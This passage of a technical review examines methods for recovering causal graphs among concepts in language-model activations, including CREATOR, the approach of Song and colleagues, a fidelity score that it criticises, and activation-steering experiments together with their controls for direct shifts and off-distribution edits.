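Most of the guarantees so far assume that data is unlimited and that the concepts obey a theorem's equations. Some researchers have tested related ideas on small networks trained on text from a simulated world, where the true causal model is known. Others have applied a discovery method to an existing language model, where they have to decide what would count as a correct answer.

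### Networks trained on a known causal model

*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) uses text from a simulated grid world with navigation tasks. A structural causal model with some hidden variables generates the text. The study uses probes to test whether a language model trained on the text represents those variables, whose true values are known from the simulation.

A probe can be accurate even when the language model has not learned the hidden variables, because the text may determine them. For example, an agent's starting square and moves determine its current position, so a flexible probe could learn to work out that position from activations that only record the moves. *Latent Causal Probing* therefore compares raw accuracy with a baseline to isolate the part that comes from what the language model has learned. It does this for both linear probes and small nonlinear networks.

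As a hypothetical control, suppose a probe learns the agent's position equally well in the original world and in a fictional version where "left" means right. The language model never learned the fictional rules, so the probe must have computed the fictional positions itself. If the true positions are instead easier to decode, the difference is evidence about the language model. The study does not recover a graph, because it takes the causal model as given.

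Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, probed for the causal arrows themselves. They constructed every linear causal model of four variables whose ten coefficients (six arrows and four constants) are each −1, 0 or 1, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict text in an invented language. Each string contains a four-letter code that identifies one of the causal models, followed by either noisy measurements of the variables, often after an intervention, or the answer to a counterfactual question, such as what V₂ would have been if V₃ had been 0.9.

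For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text contained measurements but no counterfactual answers. The transformer still answered questions about those models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average. The transformer had evidently learned something about each model from the measurements and combined this with a general method of answering.

Linear probes predicted the coefficients from the activations at the last letter of the code. For the six arrows, accuracy at the best layer was between 65% and 77% on causal models held out from the probes' training, compared with 33% by chance. Yet the transformer's answers were almost perfect, so it presumably encoded the coefficients more accurately, either nonlinearly or at later tokens. Mediocre accuracy from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

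These probes treat "V₁ raises V₂" as a single concept, like the probes for causal direction in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Lower-numbered variables always come first in the simulated models, so these probes only had to detect whether an arrow was present and what sign it had, not its direction.

A network can also encode the correct causal structure but give answers that don't match it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) studies a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that is given observational evidence and answers questions about interventions. In some of its training worlds, the correlation between two variables has the opposite sign to the causal effect. On new worlds with confounding, the transformer's answers followed the correlation, even though a linear probe could decode the causal structure from its activations.

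Simulated worlds would also allow a direct test of graph recovery. A researcher could fit a probe for each variable, run a causal discovery method on the readouts, and compare the result with the true graph. These three studies use their simulations to answer other questions.

### How CREATOR orders concepts

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* introduces CREATOR, an algorithm that takes unlabelled activations from several environments and returns a set of concepts with a causal graph. The main alternative is LiNGCReL, by Jin and Syrgkanis. Both assume linear mixing, linear relations and non-normal noise, but LiNGCReL places stricter conditions on the noise. CREATOR assumes the number of concepts is known.

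CREATOR has three steps:

1. Find a concept that has no causes. Independent component analysis proposes weighted sums of the activations in each environment. CREATOR chooses the one that comes closest, across all environments, to being independent of what is left of the activations after a linear prediction from it. It then subtracts that prediction and repeats, which yields a causal order.
2. Draw arrows from every concept to all later ones, then delete those that the data do not require.
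3. Undo as much of the mixing between concepts as the theory allows, which leaves each one mixed with the concepts that surround it.

For example, wetness might equal 0.8 times rain plus non-normal noise in one environment and 0.5 times rain plus noise in another. Rain passes the test in step 1 because subtracting the linear prediction from wetness leaves only the noise.

Wetness fails the independence test. The part of rain that wetness does not predict is uncorrelated with wetness, but the two share noise terms. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables cannot be independent if they share a non-normal variable.

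The weighted sum "wetness minus 0.8 times rain" passes in the first environment, where it is pure noise, but fails in the second because it equals the noise minus 0.3 times rain. Only rain passes in both.

Step 2 is needed because the concepts from step 1 may still be mixed with concepts earlier in the causal order. In the chain from rain through wetness to slipperiness, imagine that the algorithm returns "wetness plus half of rain" for wetness, and that the true effect of wetness on slipperiness is 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 in three environments. Slipperiness then appears to depend on the recovered wetness with those coefficients and on rain with coefficients of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.3. The rain coefficients are always −½ times the wetness coefficients, so mixing alone can explain them, and CREATOR deletes the arrow from rain to slipperiness. If rain had a direct effect that varied separately across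 environments, the coefficients would not stay in proportion.

In simulations, CREATOR recovered both graphs and concepts more accurately than LiNGCReL. The tests used 50 random causal models, with two, three, five or seven concepts and 1,000 samples per environment. CREATOR was still more accurate when the noise met LiNGCReL's stricter conditions.

Its own accuracy was still moderate. With five concepts and five environments, between 67% and 74% of the variance in the recovered concepts came from the concepts the theorem permits, where 100% would match the guarantee. Weak arrows made the causal order harder to find, and errors in the order usually led to errors in the concepts.

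In another simulation, accuracy fell little as the noise approached a normal distribution, but all three distributions compared were normal or nearly so. With exactly normal noise, every candidate passes the test in step 1, because uncorrelated normal variables are independent. Accuracy could have stayed steady because the method was already performing poorly with nearly normal noise.

### Background, condition and ending in six language models

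For the test on language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek wrote 900 stories of up to 100 words in each of three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. The three concepts are a story's background, condition and ending, and the three styles are the environments. Six other language models then processed the stories. Random weighted sums reduced the models' last-layer activations from roughly 2,048 × 25 numbers per story to 30.

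Common sense supplied the correct graph. The background of a story affects its condition and its ending, and the condition affects the ending. The table gives the number of these three arrows that each algorithm recovered:

| Language model | CREATOR | LiNGCReL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 1 |
| TinyLlama | 3 | 2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-Neo | 2 | 1 |
| BLOOM | 2 | 0 |
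| Total of 18 | 15 | 8 |

The correct graph has an arrow between every pair of concepts, so the test could not show whether the algorithms leave out arrows that should be absent. Skipping step 2 and keeping every arrow could only improve an algorithm's results.

If such an algorithm also guessed the causal order at random, it would get nine of the 18 arrows right on average. LiNGCReL did slightly worse. Random orders would get 15 or more arrows right less than 1% of the time if the six language models were independent. They are not fully independent, since they all processed the same stories, but CREATOR's score is probably better than chance.

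Part of the advantage could come from how the features were named. CREATOR returns three unlabelled features. To name them, the procedure trains a neural network to predict each feature from the language model's activations for the background keywords, and names the feature with the lowest error "background". It then uses the background and condition together to choose the "condition" from the other two, and the last feature becomes the "ending".

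This procedure relies on the assumed graph, in which only the background concept should come out unmixed. If the first feature in the recovered order mostly reflected a story's topic, and was therefore easy to predict from any part of the story, it would probably be named "background", and its outgoing arrows would count as correct.

Even a perfect score would not show what the arrows represent. Common sense describes how events in stories affect each other, but the networks may combine the three parts differently. The arrows could also reflect the order of telling. If the background comes first, activations at later tokens can depend on it, but activations at the background's tokens cannot depend on the ending. Stories that open with their ending could help distinguish between the two explanations.

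The setup also fits the equations poorly. If the mixing were linear and there were three concepts, the 30 numbers for each story could vary in only three independent directions, but stories differ in many more ways. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* presents the experiment as a proof of concept and calls for a broader evaluation.

### Delayed and instantaneous relations

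Song and colleagues use the order of tokens to help determine direction, and they model thousands of features instead of three. Their equation for feature i at token t is

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau>0}\sum_j B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \varepsilon_{t,i}.$$

The entries of B are delayed effects from features at earlier tokens, and the entries of M are instantaneous effects between features at the same token. The features come from a linear encoder and decoder, as in a sparse autoencoder. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute values of the noise and of the entries of B and M. The noise penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution rather than a normal one, because normal noise would look the same after a rotation.

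On small simulated datasets that followed this equation, the method recovered both matrices and the hidden features. At sizes closer to those of language models, with 128 to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Nonlinear methods could not run at several thousand dimensions. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS failed above 16. Both have to calculate how each concept responds to every other one, which takes about ten seconds per evaluation at several thousand dimensions. Training needs millions of evaluations, and each million would take about 116 days.

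These simulations obey the linear equation exactly, so Song and colleagues also tested the method on text with a known pattern. American appeal judgments often contain "APPEALS" near the beginning and "AFFIRMED" near the end. They looked for a pair of features that were active in legal text but not in other text, and divided the delayed coefficient between the two by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. They did the same for XML code and emails. The baseline used ordinary sparse autoencoder features and estimated the delayed effects by regression:

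| Text | Regression on ordinary features | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

A sparse matrix gives its nonzero entries high ratios, whether or not those entries are correct. Suppose one coefficient in a thousand equals 0.5 and the rest are zero. The standard deviation is then about 0.016, so each nonzero coefficient has a ratio of about 32. The penalty on B pushes most entries towards zero, but the baseline's regression equation has no such penalty. A fairer comparison would have used a sparse regression, or measured how often each method chose the right pair from many candidates.

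For their main analysis, Song and colleagues trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 50 million tokens. The trained model had 3,072 features and allowed delays of up to 20 tokens. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, its features performed about as well as those of two ordinary designs. They scored 0.67 as probes for known concepts, compared with 0.66 and 0.71, and 0.69 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.68 for both other designs. As Song and colleagues point out, none of these tests measures the relations between features.

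They judged the relations by example:

| From | To | Type | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | Delayed | 0.99 |
| Nationalities ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | Delayed | 0.81 |
| Official words | Objective adjectives ("continuous") | Delayed | 0.74 |
| Volume number in a court citation | Volume number and series | Instantaneous | 0.23 |
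| Markup tags | The code's content | Instantaneous | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | Instantaneous | 0.02 |

The delayed relations are plausible, but you could find similar ones without looking inside a network, by counting which words tend to follow which. Each coefficient is also the largest of the 20 estimated for its pair, one for each delay. Choosing the largest inflates weak relations, because the largest of 20 values of pure noise averages about 1.9 standard deviations above zero.

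The instantaneous relations mostly link overlapping features. For example, a full date contains a month, and a volume number with a series contains the volume number. In such cases the "cause" and "effect" may be one concept that the method split into two features, and a coefficient of 0.02 is hard to interpret.

The identifiability theorem behind the method does not cover these examples. It requires an invertible map between features and activations, but Song and colleagues took their main examples from a version with more features than the 768 activation entries Pythia-160M has per token. They also trained a version with 768 features, which matches the theory.

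### A fidelity score calculated within the graph

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, infer a graph from one layer of GPT-2 Medium. They used 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets, averaged the layer-12 activations over the tokens of each question, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, of which 13 are active at a time. For each dataset, they took the 64 most active features and fitted a weight matrix W to their values C by minimising

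$$\lVert C - CW\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert W\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\, h(W),$$

where h(W) is zero if the graph has no cycles. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

A graph is evaluated by removing a feature and measuring the effect on the features it points to. The Causal Fidelity Score is the effect of removing the features with the most outgoing arrows, divided by the effect of removing randomly chosen ones. The score averaged 5.65, compared with about 1 for random choice, 3.38 for ranking features by how much their activity varies, and 2.48 for ranking them by how active they are.

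However, the removal takes place in the fitted equations. The model predicts feature j on question n as the sum of C_nk W_kj over all features k. Setting feature i to zero therefore changes the prediction by C_ni W_ij. If D_i is the set of features that i points to, the effect averaged over them is

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n C_{ni}\Big)\times \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i} W_{ij}.$$

The formula calculates a feature's effect by multiplying its total activity by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. Both numbers are known once the graph is fitted, so GPT-2 does not run again. The formula would return an effect even if every arrow were wrong.

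A feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero. (Arrows with negative weights don't count, because D_i includes only weights above 0.01.) To avoid dividing by zero, the score replaces any effect below 0.001 in the denominator with 0.001. It also caps the ratio at 10, so a comparison with an unconnected feature almost always scores 10.

The score can come close to the reported 5.65 even if no connected feature has more influence than another. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows and the others all had the same effect, the average would be 5.5. The features with the most arrows would all be connected, so half of their comparisons with random features would score 10, the cap, and half would score 1. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows, and they therefore regard the score as a lower bound.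 They suggest drawing the random features only from connected ones, which would reduce the score to 1 in this example.

The random baseline is also puzzling. In the same example, comparisons of random features with each other would average 2.75, because a quarter of them score 10, a quarter score 1 and the rest score 0. The reported baseline is 1.032 on all three datasets, although their graphs differ.

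The directions of the arrows are also a problem, because they can depend on the scale of the features. Take two centred features with variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, and ignore the penalty on the weights. An arrow from the first to the second leaves a squared error of 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the reverse arrow leaves 4 + 1 × 0.75 = 4.75, so the method chooses the first arrow. Multiplying the first feature by ten raises its variance to 100 and changes the errors to 103 and 79, which reverses the arrow. In general, the arrow points from the feature with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. Giving both features the same variance would not help, because the two directions would then fit equally well.

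The results on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, raise a further doubt. The prompts contained almost no words because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only those prompts, it had very little to reason about. Yet LogiQA had the highest fidelity score, 5.77, which Meherab and colleagues attribute to its cleaner deductive structure.

### Why the equations are linear

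The three methods compare as follows:

| | CREATOR | Song and colleagues | Meherab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Six language models | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Medium |
| Concepts | 3 | 3,072 in the main examples | 64 per dataset |
| Basis for direction | Differences between story styles, non-normal noise | Token order, non-normal noise | No cycles, smallest squared error |
| Standard of success | Common sense about stories | Known text patterns and plausible examples | A score calculated from the fitted graph |

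All three find features without labels instead of using labelled probes, and someone interprets the features afterwards. They also assume linear relations between concepts, for different reasons.

CREATOR's first step depends on linearity because both independent component analysis and the theorem of Darmois and Skitovitch concern weighted sums of independent noise. Song and colleagues choose linear equations mainly so the calculation fits on existing hardware. They accept that language models are nonlinear, but argue that linear approximations have worked well in other research on networks' internal workings and are easier to understand. Meherab and colleagues list the linear equation as one limitation of their work.

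These methods can give misleading results when a relation is curved, even if the relation never changes. In the earlier example, wetness was 1 − exp(−rain/2). Increasing rainfall from 0 to 1 millimetre raises wetness by 0.39, but increasing it from 3 to 4 millimetres raises wetness by only 0.09. If one corpus describes drizzle and another describes storms, a linear method will estimate different strengths for the arrow from rain to wetness, even though the mechanism is the same.

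CREATOR could also get the causal order wrong. A linear prediction of wetness from rain leaves a curved residual that still depends on rain, so rain would fail the test for having no causes. The algorithm would then choose the candidate with the least dependence, which might not be rain.

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* suggests a possible extension to nonlinear relations with additive noise. As long as the mixing is linear, some weighted sum of the activations still equals the first concept in the causal order, so one could find that concept, remove its influence and repeat. The search for that sum would have to change, though, because CREATOR takes its candidates from independent component analysis, which requires the activations to be a linear function of the noise terms. Nonlinear relations between concepts violate this requirement.

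### Work that drops the linear assumption

Several recent methods use a trained transformer to find causes among observed variables, without requiring linear relations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) trains a transformer to predict time series and uses gradients to find which past values influence its predictions. The paper checks this by shifting each input by one standard deviation and measuring the change in the output. The two measures correlated strongly on both linear and nonlinear data, but more strongly on linear data. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart extract a graph of discrete events, such as those in vehicle diagnostics, from a network already trained to predict the next event.

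An earlier study, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), similarly looks for causal structure among the tokens a GPT model receives, but it relates attention to a linear model with normally distributed noise. In all these studies, the variables are the network's inputs, so nobody has to recover hidden concepts from activations first.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) construct graphs of concepts in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. Their method doesn't use linear equations, and it allows cycles in the graphs. They have a language model classify texts, for example by diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a patient's description. The same model then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and records for each text which diagnoses each concept supports. It also rewrites the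 texts to change one concept at a time, which gives the algorithm that infers the graph more combinations of concepts to learn from.

The concept values come from the model's written answers to separate prompts, so the graph describes how those answers vary together. The model may not use the same concepts when it classifies the text. Some of the graph's structure is also built in, because each concept's value is the set of diagnoses it supports, which ties it to the prediction. The method also assumes that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts.

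The rewriting step may also hide strong relations. The method rejects a rewritten text if more than one or two other concepts change along with the target. Suppose rain affects wetness, slipperiness and puddles. A natural rewrite that removed the rain would change all three and be rejected, so the remaining data would understate how much depends on rain.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no correct graph to compare against, so they tested whether each concept's supposed causes predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. The supposed causes were better predictors in tests of three language models on three tasks. This supports the links in the graphs more than their directions, because a concept's effects can predict it as well as its causes can.

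## Editing activations to test a causal link

An experimenter who can change a network's activations does not have to infer causal relations from recorded data. To test whether the network uses rain to compute wetness, the experimenter edits the activations so that the rain probe returns a different value, lets the rest of the network run, and reads wetness at a later layer. The effects come from the network itself, rather than from fitted equations as in the removal test of Meherab and colleagues.

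### Readable concepts that do nothing

Recorded activations are not enough to establish a causal link. In Geiger and colleagues' tiny network, the first unit holds i + j, and a probe reads this sum perfectly, but the output does not depend on that unit. The unit's recorded activations would be the same if the output did depend on it.

Their test is the *interchange intervention*, which copies a value from one run into another. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network first computes i + j and then adds k. On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. Under this hypothesis, replacing the sum 1 + 2 with the sum 4 + 5 from a second input, (4, 5, 6), should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. In the tiny network, copying the first unit leaves the output at 6. Copying the middle unit, which holds the whole total, gives 15. So neither unit plays the role of i + j in the hypothesis.

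Geiger and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, an early transformer that they trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Probes recovered the logical relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested. In the interchange interventions, copying that relation changed the answer as predicted at only a few locations.

Editing a concept at one location can have no effect even if the task depends on that concept. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies a probe that decodes the carry in arithmetic problems. On 73 problems, pushing the activations along the probe's direction made the model favour the answer with a different carry no more than equally large pushes in three perpendicular directions did. The answer depends on the carry, and the edit changed only one token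 at one layer, so the model may have stored the carry at another token or in another form.

### Planning an edit

An edit has to come at the right depth. If the network has already derived wetness from rain by layer 8, an edit to rain at layer 10 comes too late. An edit at layer 2 may come before the network has computed whether it rained. A null result therefore applies only to the locations tested. Ten concepts form 90 ordered pairs, and a 28-layer network has 378 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, so there are 34,020 possible tests for a single token.

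The choice of vector matters too. In an earlier example, one unit of rain moved the activations by (1, 0), one unit of wetness moved them by (0.6, 0.8), and the pure rain probe was (1, −0.75). Adding the probe's weights to the activations would raise rain by 1.56 and lower wetness by 0.94, because

$$(1, -0.75) = 1.56\,(1, 0) - 0.94\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

To change rain alone, the experimenter has to add the steering vector, (1, 0). A perfect probe can make a poor edit.

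If the relation is curved, the test requires edits of several sizes. For example, more rain makes little difference to a street that is already wet. Applying these edits to texts that describe different amounts of rain can trace the curve without assuming its form.

### The direct shift

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the activations it receives. An edit δ therefore reaches later layers at the same token unchanged, along with any change r(δ) in what the layers in between add. If w_B is the later probe for concept B, its readout changes by

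$$w_B\cdot\delta \;+\; w_B\cdot r(\delta).$$

Only the second term involves computation by the network. Suppose we edit rain by adding a vector of size 5 along a unit direction u, and the dot product of u with the wetness probe is 0.2. The first term is then 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, so the wetness readout rises by 1.0 even if the edit changes no later component's output. This direct shift is the overlap between readouts of a single vector, carried forward to a later layer.

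The simplest control is to subtract the direct shift from the total change in the readout. If the direct shift is 1.0 and the wetness readout rises by 1.5 in total, the later components contributed 0.5. If the readout rises by only 0.3, they lowered it by 0.7, and an experimenter who ignored the direct shift would wrongly conclude that they raised it.

Another control is to make the edit orthogonal to the wetness probe. If the probe's weights have length 1, the experimenter can replace u with u − 0.2w_B, which makes the direct shift zero. If u is also the rain probe, the edit keeps most of its effect on the rain readout, which still moves by 0.96 per unit.

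The experimenter can also force each later attention and MLP component to add what it added in the unedited run. The readout then moves only by the direct shift. Releasing one component at a time shows which components respond to the edit. A related method can separate direct from indirect effects among concepts. If rain affects slipperiness only through wetness, resetting wetness to its unedited value between the two layers should remove the effect of editing rain.

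Reading wetness at a later token avoids the direct shift at the edited token, because only attention can carry the edit from one token to another. But attention may copy the edit to the later token, where it will raise the wetness readout directly, whether or not there is a causal link.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses another control. It adds a vector that makes the model perform a particular task, then subtracts the same vector at a later layer. Subtracting it soon after the edit removed the task-specific effect, and much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network. The first few layers after the edit had evidently not yet turned it into a lasting change.

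Subtracting the direct shift is exact only if the probe reads the raw activations. Transformers usually rescale activations to a standard length before using them, and some probes read the rescaled version. If the activations have length 10, an orthogonal edit of size 5 increases the length to 11.2, and rescaling then reduces a wetness readout from 3 to 2.7. Holding the components fixed and rescaling afterwards would also measure this change.

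Comparing the rain edit with random edits does not solve the problem. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector and a unit probe typically has a magnitude of about 1/64. A random edit of size 5 therefore directly shifts the wetness probe's reading by roughly 0.08, while the rain edit shifts it by 1.0. The rain edit would appear to have a specific effect on wetness even if the network ignored both edits.

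*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) edits a vision-language model's activations along the axis of a position probe and compares the result with equally large edits orthogonal to the probe. Edits along the axis moved the probe's readout in the expected direction 90% of the time and, at one edit size, about 82 times as far as the orthogonal edits. The paper concludes that later computation uses the direction. However, only edits along the axis shift the readout directly, which would also produce a large difference even if later computation did not use the direction.

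The direct path from an edit to a model's words is a real causal path because the output layer, unlike a probe, is part of the network. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) approximates the effect of an edit by passing the added vector straight through the output layer. Across 24 pairs of opposed concepts, steering failed when a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the output layer.

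### Whether steering one concept disturbs others

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) edited one concept and measured the effects on others. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found the feature that correlated best with each value of each concept. Most features were sensitive to only one concept. They then set one feature to five times its maximum value and used probes on the last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

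Their selectivity score divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on all the others. Their independence score divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that other features have on that concept. Both scores averaged between 0.23 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly the concepts correlated in the training data. If selectivity is 0.3 and an edit can affect seven to nine values of other concepts, the average unintended effect is about 40% as large as the intended one.

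An auditor who drew an arrow for every such effect would connect tense with sentiment, although tense does not determine sentiment in these sentences. The scores also include any direct shift in the readouts. If a feature's vector overlaps with the probes for several concepts, their last-layer readouts would move together even if the layers in between did not respond.

Another of their results fits this explanation. Editing two features at once changed the readouts by almost exactly the sum of the separate changes (R² ≥ 0.98). Direct shifts always add, because w_B·(δ₁ + δ₂) = w_B·δ₁ + w_B·δ₂. The changes could also have nearly added up because the later layers responded almost linearly. Subtracting the direct shift from each effect would distinguish the two explanations.

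### Edits outside the usual range

Suppose every text about rain also implies a wet street. Raising the value for rain at one layer while leaving the value for wetness at zero produces activations for a rainy day with a dry street, a combination the network has never had to process. The more closely two concepts are related, the more unusual the activations become when only one is edited, and the network's response may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text.

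*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid even when every copied value is natural. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. The same happens for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In real networks, Grant and colleagues found that edited activations diverged from natural ones for three common methods: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and interchange interventions along learned directions.

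Some divergence between edited and natural activations is harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of an edit to zero, that part cannot affect later computation. Other edits may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The output can then change as predicted, but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without changing the accuracy of the interventions.

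*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the size of its edits to Gemma 3's activations with natural variation. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. For natural activations at the same positions, the central 90% of pairs had similarities of 0.997 or more and length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The edits therefore kept length within this natural range, but may not have done so for direction, since a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8.1 degrees, compared with 4.4 degrees for 0.997. A stronger argument in the same paper is that edits at other tokens disturbed the activations about as much without having the same effect.

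A large enough edit can also break the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. With one setting of its main probe, the edited model's compliance rate was 0.276 by automatic scoring, but 98.3% of the texts were repetition loops. Of the directions tested, the one that separated the classes most clearly raised compliance to only 0.156, while the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 0.456 before repetition became severe.

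Setting activations to natural values does not guarantee an effect either. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replacing the last token's activations with those from a prompt that demonstrates the task correctly had almost no effect. The steering vector also had almost no effect when scaled down to a natural size. Steering with the original, larger vector therefore worked without restoring the state that the model reaches by itself.

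When a concept's values lie on a curve, editing an activation in a straight line from one value to another moves it away from the activations the model normally produces. For example, if a model places the days of the week on a circle, a straight line between two opposite points passes through the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curve instead.

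### Probe accuracy and causal effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when in training a readable concept starts to affect the output. The study covers six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight points in training and on four families of tasks. At each point, Xun trained a probe to predict the correct answer and added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations. Xun then measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct token and the best alternative, and compared the edit's effect on this gap with that of random edits of the same size.

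From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, every probe scored at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance. But the edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of random edits in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The largest effect was 0.016, which changes the odds between the two tokens by less than 2%. Larger edits were no more effective. The same pattern appeared, with weaker effects, in an attempt to replicate the study on two OLMo-2 models.

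Of the other five combinations, one helped the correct answer and four hurt it. If no edit had a real effect, five or more of 48 independent tests would cross the threshold about 7% of the time. The four harmful combinations are less likely to be due to chance, because all of them occurred in the first 2,000 steps.

The early probe accuracy may reflect the prompts more than the models. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answers were barely better than chance, at 0.524, so the probe may have detected wording that the model had not learned to use. The null results from late in training are more informative, because that model scored 0.909 by then. However, they come from edits along the probe weights, which need not match the steering vector.

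Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found what looks like the opposite order. For 12 linguistic concepts in two Pythia models, they measured how sensitive the prediction loss was to changes in the directions a probe uses, and subtracted the same measure for probes trained on random labels. Sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 in the other.

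The two results are compatible, partly because most of the peaks for the classification tasks came between steps 64 and 1,000 and so were largely over by Xun's first checkpoint. Another reason is that Wang and colleagues averaged sensitivity to small changes over ordinary text, while Xun edited activations and looked for an effect on one particular answer. A direction can affect predictions in general without controlling that answer.

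Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why effects vary so much. They measure a concept's expression by the total probability of the tokens associated with it. For a small edit v, this probability changes by approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\mathrm{corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Here Jv is the change in the model's score for each possible next token, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for others. The standard deviations and correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, measures how much the edit changes the output. The second, *responsiveness*, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. The third, *alignment*, measures whether the edit favours those tokens over others.

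For example, let capacity be 0.5 and alignment 0.4. If words for rain have a total probability of 10%, responsiveness is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 and the edit adds about 6 percentage points per unit. In a text where rain would be out of place, their probability might be 0.1%. Responsiveness is then 0.032, and the same edit adds about 0.6 points per unit.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using 16,000 passages of web text. They edited activations at one of the last eight tokens and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that the edit suppressed its own concept. The formula is an identity for small edits, so some reduction was inevitable. The experiment measured the size of the reductions and gave evidence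 that the pattern also holds for larger edits.

Capacity was typically concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of thousands. The best direction for promoting a concept also varied with the text. In most of the models, the best directions in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. An experimenter who tests one fixed direction on one kind of text could therefore miss a real effect.

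They also trained "causal probes" restricted to 128 high-capacity directions. These detected concepts with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, and improved the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently get much of their accuracy from directions that the rest of the network hardly uses.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* works backwards from the readout. It replaces each layer's MLP part with a sparse set of features and traces which of them contributed to a probe's readout. A second trace, on the same text, finds the features that contributed to the next token. Some features appear in only one of the two traces, and the study removed each of these sets in turn. For Gemma-2-2B, the results at layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness were:

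| Probe | Features removed | Change in readout | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.5 before removal) | Only in the probe's trace | −61.2 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Only in the token's trace | −0.7 | 100% |
| Truthfulness (41.9 before removal) | Only in the probe's trace | −12.0 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Only in the token's trace | −0.03 | 100% |

Two of these findings are almost guaranteed, because the traces select features for their contributions to the readout or the token. The informative finding is that the toxicity readout fell by more than half while the next token stayed the same in every text. The concept might still have influenced later words, which the test did not measure. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and removing the probe's own features in Llama-3.2-1B barely changed the truthfulness readout.

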